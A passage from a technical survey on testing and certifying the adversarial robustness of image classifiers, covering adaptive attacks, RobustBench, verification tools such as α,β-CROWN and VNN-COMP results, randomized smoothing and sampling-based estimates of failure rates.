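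Attacks on classifiers that use randomness need a different correction, because a gradient computed from one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. One of the nine methods resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack over many more random choices was computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced the accuracy to zero.

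Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading a search:

- a single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
- an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none;
- a larger radius doesn't raise the attack's success.

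The second sign was already in the thermometer paper, where images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. The last sign appeared in Kindermans and Staats' experiment with curves, where measured accuracy rose again at larger radii.

These five signs can expose a bad evaluation, but their absence doesn't prove that a classifier's robustness is real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating it as proof, and point out that some classifiers with obfuscated gradients show none of the signs.

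### Fitting the search to the classifier

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after studying how a particular classifier works. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing a defence included one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and, using only known techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

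Xiao's network in the table uses one of the thirteen designs, k-Winners-Take-All, which its inventors built to defeat gradient searches. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient at any point describes the loss only between jumps. The inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This took two million gradient computations per image and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

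AutoAttack had only partly exposed the problem. On the network in the table, which has the same design, it reduced the reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%. Restarting Square Attack 30 times then reduced it to 7.4%. A standard suite of attacks is a good minimum test, as Croce and Hein describe theirs, but it can still greatly overestimate the robustness of an unusual design.

Sometimes the evaluator has to change the search objective. Another of the thirteen defences added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the network's scores shifted suspiciously. Its inventors claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. PGD makes a network abnormally confident in the wrong class, and the detector recognised that abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image almost the same scores as an ordinary photograph of another class,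 even after the noise was added. All of these attacks fooled the classifier and escaped the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so the quality of a robustness test depends on the skill and persistence of whoever runs it. A report that merely mentions an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### RobustBench

The maintainers of a public leaderboard can't tailor an attack to every entry, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts which classifiers can enter. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that run an optimisation while processing an input, because standard attacks are unreliable on all three types.

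Each dataset has a fixed radius, which in the largest-coordinate distance is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and apply each of its four attacks only to images that survived the previous ones. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, the software warns that the figure may be too high. This automatically checks for the second of the five signs. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and a separate column records the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

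*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary networks, whose accuracy would show how much the robust ones have given up. RobustBench's exclusions also affect comparisons with its figures. Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network starts from random internal states, so they had to test it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. They therefore present leaderboard figures only as context.

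Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use, because small pixel changes may not represent the problems a classifier will have in deployment. They also found that robust accuracy varies greatly between classes for the same network. It was especially low for deer when perturbations were measured by their largest coordinate, a weakness that can't be seen from the overall average.

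### Planting mislabelled training images

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue more generally that average robust accuracy hides the weakest inputs. A robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 doesn't tell a developer how little it takes to break the inputs that are easiest to attack. They propose to expose such weaknesses with canaries, which are training images with deliberately wrong labels:

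1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training image, compute the margin m, which is the score of the true class minus the score of the runner-up class.
2. Estimate how far the margin could fall within the radius, using m − ε·‖∇m‖₁. The last factor adds up the sizes of the margin's gradient over all pixel values.
3. Select the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates (500 images for CIFAR-10). Change each one's label to the runner-up class and leave the image alone.
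4. Train a new network on the altered set with the robust training method under test, and keep the canaries to which it gives the planted label.
5. From each of these canaries, run PGD towards the true label.

When trained with the adversarial method of Mądry and colleagues, the network learned the planted label for 67.4% of the canaries. PGD restored the true label for 91.1% of these within 8/255, and for 61.1% within 4/255. By comparison, attacks at 8/255 succeeded on 36.8% of the test images that the same network classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard tests largely miss. They also tried two training methods that provide proofs of robustness. The canaries had much smaller proven radii than ordinary images, but no search found a change of label within a proven radius.

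The comparison between 91.1% and 36.8% is misleading because the ordinary attack turns a correct label into a wrong one, while the canary search turns a wrong label into the correct one. If a tiny change restores the correct label, the planted error occupies only a small region around the image, and an error that small is hardly a fault in the network.

Jung and Szyller's control experiment also suggests that the planted labels contribute little to the high recovery rate. They matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar margin estimate. The network gave the runner-up label to 23.8% of these images, and PGD restored the true label for 99.2% of that group, with smaller changes on average than for the canaries. In another experiment, PGD recovered 65.6% of canaries that appeared once in training and 66.0% of similarly chosen images not used in training.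 When each canary appeared ten times, recovery fell to 35.9%. They accept that ordinary training data already contains easily recovered images, and say that planting wrong labels makes the failure appear more often.

The argument about averages is sound, but it doesn't depend on canaries. A simpler test would rank ordinary test images by the same margin estimate and attack the lowest-ranked ones in the usual direction. Developers also can't use the canary audit on a finished classifier, because planting the labels requires a new training run. In the example above, that run produced a network with 81.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 84.2% without canaries. The audit therefore tests a training method, and the deployed network may behave differently.

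### Searching over changes that people can describe

A pixel search can show that an error is nearby, but not much about when the classifier will fail in use. A search over parameters such as viewpoint or background can find failures like "misclassifies mugs when the inside is visible", which a developer can check with photographs and perhaps fix with new training data. CMA-Search and ViewFool search this way. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a more general tool for testing vision systems before deployment.

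3DB renders scenes, passes them to a classifier and records the results. The tester has to supply:

- 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise;
- environments to place them in;
- the changes that the classifier should withstand, such as rotation, zoom or a new texture;
- a search policy that decides which combinations to render;
- the classifier itself.

Leclerc and colleagues used it to test a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, using objects from 16 classes. Varying several parameters together revealed failures that separate tests would have missed. For example, the network was usually very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one brightly lit mountain background. Average accuracy also varied fivefold between two of the backgrounds. In another test, they covered household objects and fruit with animal skins. Accuracy on images the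 network had previously classified correctly fell by 90% to 95%, and the network named the animal more often than the object. This shows that the network relies on texture, but objects with animal-skin textures are rare, so the result doesn't predict how often the classifier would fail in use.

The results depend heavily on the 3D models. In an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised the baseball model 100% of the time and the bowl model 17.5% of the time. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, its accuracy was 66% for baseballs and 84% for bowls. It recognised the mug model only 13.4% of the time in the easy pose, compared with 42% on photographs, yet Leclerc and colleagues chose the mug for their most detailed study, with 408 backgrounds. Some of the failures on the mug may reflect an unusual model or a flaw in the rendering. Leclerc and colleagues report that their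 findings carry over to the physical world, but a tester should still compare every model with photographs before attributing failures to the classifier.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten settings for each of five parameters make 100,000 images per object. Even that grid is coarse, because ten settings around a full circle are 36 degrees apart, while Alcorn and colleagues found that rotations of about 8 to 10 degrees were typically enough to cause an error. As with pixel searches, a search that finds no failures may simply have missed them.

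### What a report of the test must state

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for others to try to refute. Their example is 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the network. Such a claim specifies the neighbourhood and the radius. For a simulation, the equivalent is a list of the parameters and their ranges. A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without this information, because robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another, as the ViewFool results showed for pixels and viewpoints.

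Results at a single radius can also be misleading. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks at several radii. The table shows the networks' accuracies, calculated from the reported error rates.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
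| Loss designed for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial, with a term that widens margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins for several distance measures | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a radius of 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. A developer could make it look like the best or the worst of them by choosing the radius. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the radius. They checked 22 conference papers on robustness and found that 12 gave results for only one radius.

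The search budget includes the attacks used, the number of steps and restarts, and any adaptation to the classifier. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts can often lower accuracy by 10 points or more. Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by increasing it until accuracy stops falling, as Habibi and colleagues did with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps of PGD. Assuming that attackers have little time doesn't justify a small budget because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a classifier is no more robust if finding its failures takes ten seconds instead of one.

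Evaluators should also report how many inputs they tested, how they chose them, and whether the percentage counts inputs that were misclassified before the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per network. If those images are a random sample, the margin of error is up to 3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish many entries on a leaderboard.

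Finally, the figure may change when the developer retrains the network. Habibi and colleagues trained five networks, whose robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. In Jung and Szyller's audit, three training runs gave recovery rates between 88.5% and 91.1%. But Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks from different seeds, and the share of images with a robustness proof differed by up to 83 points between networks. A developer should therefore test the classifier again after retraining it.

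## Proving that no failure exists near an input

Ruling out failures near an image requires a proof that covers every point in its neighbourhood. Write z_j(x′) for the score that a network gives class j at the input x′. For an image x with correct label y, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

z_y(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ within distance ε of x.

Every point that an attack visits gives an upper bound on the smallest value of this difference. A verifier calculates a lower bound, and if that bound is positive, the image counts towards certified accuracy.

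*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the usual definitions, in which a verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for some robust images, which makes certified accuracy lower than robust accuracy. Complete verifiers often run out of time in practice, which has the same effect.

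### Interval and linear bounds

Interval propagation is the simplest sound method. It calculates the range of each quantity in the network from the ranges of the quantities before it. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3, and a positive score means the correct class. At the input (1, 0), the score is 0.3. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are therefore between 0.8 and 1.2, and so are h₁ and h₂. Their difference is between −0.4 and 0.4, so the score is between −0.1 and 0.7. Because this range includes negative scores, it proves nothing.

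A score of −0.1 is impossible because it would require both h₁ = 0.8, which happens only at x₁ = 0.9, and h₂ = 1.2, which happens only at x₁ = 1.1. Interval propagation ignores that both units depend on the same x₁. Keeping the linear relation avoids this error. Both ReLU inputs are always positive here, so the score equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂. It is between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves that the network is robust at this input.

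If the input z of a ReLU can be either negative or positive, no single linear formula gives its output. A verifier can still place the output between two straight lines. For z between l < 0 and u > 0,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A method called CROWN substitutes such lines from the last layer back to the first. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true score in the neighbourhood, and its minimum is easy to calculate. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts the values of α by gradient ascent to make this minimum as high as possible.

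### Splitting the problem into cases

Even the best lines are sometimes too loose. In the same network, for example, both ReLU inputs range from −0.14 to 0.42 within a radius of 0.14 of the input (0.14, 0).

| Method | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.12 |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | −0.05 |
| Linear bounds with the best α, 0.75 | −0.015 |
| Linear bounds after splitting into two cases | 0.02 |

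The last row uses two cases, depending on whether x₁ + x₂ is negative. If it is, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.3. Otherwise h₂ equals x₁ + x₂, and because h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂, the score is at least 0.3 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.02. Both lower bounds are positive, so the network is robust here too.

A network with k such ReLUs could require up to 2ᵏ cases. Branch and bound tries to avoid most of them by splitting only where the bounds are still too loose. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with linear bounds:

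1. Calculate linear bounds for the whole neighbourhood, with optimised values of α.
2. If the lower limit isn't positive, choose a ReLU and split the problem according to the sign of its input.
3. Calculate new bounds for each case. The β-CROWN part of the method includes the condition that defines the case in this calculation.
4. Drop the cases with a positive lower limit and split the others again, until no cases remain, a real failure turns up or time runs out.

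The program does these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer solver.

### Networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 tasks solved in the main track, 1,493 of them by proof (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in July 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Nearly a third of the 2026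 tasks involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and it solved 91% of the other tasks. The set of tasks changes from year to year, so the two totals don't measure progress.

The table shows the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN on six groups of tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
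| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for VGG-16, the largest network, though some of those tasks allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 tasks unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tasks exclude images that simple linear bounds could certify, so the shares in the table are not certified accuracies.

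The competition also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then calculates linear bounds without splitting into cases. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The gap overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some task sets excluded easy images. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

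The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

In 2026, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The proofs may be genuine, but they need checking because the task set is a poor test of whether they are. Its designers removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, so other tools were unlikely to find counterexamples that would expose a false proof. A program that always answered "proved" could have had the same score. The designers warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

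### Wrong verdicts caused by rounding

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, calculating this from left to right and rounding down gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first gives 1, so the result depends on the order of operations. A verifier can therefore prove that the exact network is robust even though the program that runs makes an error.

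Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit floating-point error. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. The risk is greatest when the proven margin is tiny. A rounding error of one millionth couldn't overturn the lower limit of 0.1 in the first example above.

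At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published results both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 0.000001. For 2026, they required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted neighbourhood and recomputed the output with fixed software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools that had claimed a proof.

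The competition's error totals don't measure how often rounding causes a wrong verdict, because they combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. In 2026 the total was 1 for α,β-CROWN and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. In 2025 SobolBox had 55 errors with no tolerance and 437 with a small tolerance, but it estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, so its proofs would be unsound even with exact arithmetic.

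*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks with known answers. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. One tool, CBMC, was wrong in nearly a quarter of its definite verdicts, but these errors were false alarms. Another, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring some unsafe programs safe.

### Current certified accuracies

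Training can make a network easier to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with a worst-case loss calculated from intervals. Ladner and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. The verifier α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Each radius is the most that any pixel value may change.

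| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

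At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide network but isn't necessarily more robust. Some of the images that timed out may be robust, so the standard network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's from 60.3% to 74.6%. The 2,994 time-outs across the six networks add up to about 35 days of computation if run one after another.

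At 8/255, few images timed out, so the standard network's robust accuracy must be between 35.5% and 36.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained to resist attacks at the same radius, has 93.7% ordinary accuracy. With current methods, training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy, in this comparison by 36 points.

### A vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size or design. It replaces a classifier f with a new classifier that adds random normal noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate and f gives the correct label with probability p, where p is more than one half. The vote then returns the correct label for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

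σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used the same expression, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), to estimate the distance to an error when the decision boundary is flat. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote stays correct at any smaller distance. When the input moves by a distance d, the probability of the correct label falls most if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. It then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is still above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

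For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could reduce the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 99% to 63%, but the correct label would still be the majority.

The guarantee covers all perturbations up to that length, including ones that no attack has found. It applies to the vote and not to f itself, which may still have errors very close to the image. It is also much weaker when perturbations are measured by other distances, such as the largest change to any one value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 5/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.16. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by less than 1/255 is enough to reach that length.

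Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on an estimate from noisy copies and holds only with a stated confidence. If the network labels every copy correctly, about 690 copies are enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Doubling the certified radius to 2.33 at the same σ requires p to be at least 0.9999984, which takes about 4.2 million copies. Ordinary predictions need fewer copies but still require running the network many times.

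The other drawback is lower accuracy, because f has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius in the example. Ford and colleagues' network often failed on new noisy images with less than a third as much noise. Adding more noise can even reduce the radius. For example, if doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.8, the radius drops from 0.58 to 0.42.

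### Certificates for rotation and camera movement

Verifiers can also handle changes of viewpoint if the resulting images are described in a form they accept. The MetaRoom tasks in VNN-COMP use indoor scenes stored as dense point clouds, so a program can calculate the view from any camera position. For a small range of movement, the benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must prove that the classifier labels every image within those limits correctly.

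α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in 2026 and found counterexamples for 6. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The 8-degree rotations that typically made Inception-v3 fail are 32,000 times as large.

Converting camera movement into pixel limits also adds images that no camera could take. Moving along one axis changes all 5,376 values of a MetaRoom image together, but the limits allow each value to change independently. A proof still covers every real view in the range, but a counterexample may not be a real view.

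Another approach is to attach a generator to the classifier and verify the two as a single network. In one set of VNN-COMP tasks, a generator produces sheared (slanted) versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the classifier's label for every generator setting in a range. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 tasks, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so their usefulness depends on how accurately it imitates real shearing.

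Randomized smoothing can use random angles instead of pixel noise. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and p is 0.99, the same formula certifies rotations of up to 23 degrees. This works directly if a renderer can produce the view at every angle. With an ordinary photograph, the program has to rotate the pixel grid and fill in values between pixels, so rotating twice doesn't give exactly the same image as rotating once by the total angle. A valid certificate must allow for that difference.

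### Inputs that nobody has checked

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that proofs at selected inputs cannot establish that a classifier is robust. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. At the point where it changes, the classifier isn't robust at any radius, however small.

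Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers between 0 and 1. It switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946, and the closest training point is 0.7, so a check of the training data would find the classifier robust at every radius below 0.0054. But at the switch point, an arbitrarily small change can alter the label. They conclude that VNN-COMP's method of choosing inputs from datasets is inadequate, and that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so".

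The mathematical point is correct, but it refutes only the claim that a classifier is robust at every possible input. No useful classifier could be, because its label has to change somewhere between the classes. These changes matter when they happen close to inputs that actually occur. The classifier that separates Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres by length changes its label at infinitely many points, but all of them are at least 0.15 from both spheres.

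Each proof covers every point in the neighbourhood of one test image, but none outside it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, and it estimates the share of all inputs from the same distribution that the verifier could certify. The 35.5% in the table is based on 10,000 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Le and Cao used 100 images per network, so their margin can be as large as 10 points.

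Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They point out that the guarantee is only probabilistic, that a limited sample may misrepresent the distribution, and that inputs outside the distribution can still occur. For example, a certified accuracy measured on daytime photographs doesn't apply to a camera used at night. Even under unchanged conditions, a developer can't use it to determine whether the classifier will be robust on the next image.

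After deployment, a developer can run the verifier on each new image if the application can wait for the answer. A successful check proves only that the classifier's label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, because nobody has yet supplied the correct label. A misclassified image can also pass if the classifier gives the same wrong label to every input in the neighbourhood.

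## Estimating failure rates by sampling, and what standards ask for

A verifier has to rule out every failure near an input, which takes too long for many networks. Sampling is cheaper, but it answers a different question: how often does a random perturbation cause a failure? For an input x with correct label y, probabilistic robustness is

P[ f(x + δ) = y ],

where the random perturbation δ comes from a stated distribution, such as pixel noise of a given strength. A tester can estimate this probability for any classifier by drawing perturbations and counting the correct labels. Local robustness is stricter, because a single failing point nearby rules it out.

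In high dimensions, random sampling can miss failures that lie close to an image. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at a distance of 1 from an image with 3,072 values. If a random perturbation has length 5, its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of 5/√3,072, or about 0.09. The boundary is therefore about 11 standard deviations away, and fewer than one perturbation in 10²⁸ crosses it. A tester who drew a billion perturbations would see no failures and correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below three in a billion. But a search that moves straight towards the boundary finds a failure at a distance of 1, a fifth of the length of the random perturbations.

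### Estimating very low failure rates

To estimate a failure rate p to within about 10%, plain sampling needs roughly 100/p samples. For a rate of one in a billion, that means running the network 100 billion times for a single image. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid most of this work with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They give each perturbed input a value s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so s ≥ 0 means a failure. The method then works as follows:

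1. Draw N random perturbations and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level L that the top 10% of samples reach, or zero if that level would be above zero.
3. Discard the samples below L and copy the others at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below L.
5. Repeat from step 2 until L reaches zero, then multiply together the shares of samples that reached each level.

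For the flat boundary above, about 28 rounds with a share of 10% would bring the estimate down to 10⁻²⁸. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per round in their first experiment. With those settings, 28 rounds would take about 280 million runs of the network.

That experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties checked, 172 were known to have counterexamples. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples found no counterexample for 8 of these. Splitting found one for all 172, typically in three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method could report a failure for the other 328 properties, because both count a sample as a failure only if the network gets it wrong.

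On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes for one image at one radius, so 10,000 test images would take 35 to 104 days.

A failure rate can also show changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training for provable robustness at a radius of 0.1. Its robustness also improved at a radius of 0.2, but its robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

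If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the tester has to stop at some minimum probability. In the digit experiment this was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Reaching that minimum does not prove that no failure exists because, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge, failures may lie in a region with smaller or zero probability. The samples also reach failures by following rising values of s, so they can miss an isolated failure region, as PGD can.

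### Training that tolerates a few failures

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives up too much accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations. They count an input as robust if at most a share ρ of random perturbations cause an error. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. Financial analysts use this average, called the conditional value at risk, to measure an investment's worst outcomes.

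In the table, random noise changes each pixel value independently by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The PGD attack has the same limits. The last column shows the share of test images for which at most 1% of random perturbations caused an error.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | At most 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
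| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | Probabilistic | 99.3% | 26.0% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the probabilistic method keeps almost all of the ordinary accuracy and is the best of the three against random noise, but it provides no protection against an attack. On MNIST it has little apparent benefit, since it beats adversarial training by only 0.2 points under noise and trails it by 68 points under attack.

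The CIFAR-10 result is partly explained by how little this noise moves an image towards a boundary. In the direction of a flat boundary, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a boundary 0.042 away produces a failure rate of 1%. An image whose boundary is farther away passes the test. The attack may use perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 40 times the 0.042 distance.

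The same geometry explains a theorem in the paper. For two normally distributed classes, Robey and colleagues prove that in high dimensions a classifier can be robust to all but a fixed share ρ of perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy, while the loss from requiring robustness to every perturbation does not shrink. If the noise fills a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, allowing failure on 1% of perturbations reduces the distance that the classifier must withstand from ε to about 0.04ε, so it has to give up little accuracy.

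They also state that probabilistically robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, a claim that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. Their proof covers only some specially constructed sets of classifiers.

### One figure for the whole distribution

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that results like those in the last column depend on the chosen tolerance and rest on too few samples. According to them, Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would then pass the 1% test about 40% of the time. Establishing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 perturbations with no failures.

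Mu and Lim propose a measure without a tolerance, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability that a classifier correctly labels a random point in the neighbourhood of a random input. To bound it, they test each input statistically. If a share q of inputs pass a test for a failure rate of at most κ, and the test has an error probability of at most α, then tower robustness is at least

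(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α).

When κ and α are both at their default of 0.1, this bound can't exceed 74% even if every input passes. Smaller values of κ and α bring it closer to the true value. The evaluation covered six training methods, with 10,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the method of Robey and colleagues had the highest lower bound, 90.6%, and adversarial training was second with slightly over 80%.

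The bound seems unnecessary, because tower robustness is just accuracy on noisy images, which a tester can measure directly. Robey and colleagues had already measured it with the same noise, and their network averaged 93.8%, with a margin of error of about half a point on 10,000 test images.

Mu and Lim's lower bound does not guarantee adversarial robustness, although they write that it does. A network trained with the same method has only 0.7% accuracy under attack. Tower robustness is an average over inputs, so a value of 99% could mean that every input fails under 1% of perturbations or that 1% of inputs fail under all of them. A developer would want to know which, because only the second case has a particular group of inputs to fix.

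### Sensor noise and other natural disturbances

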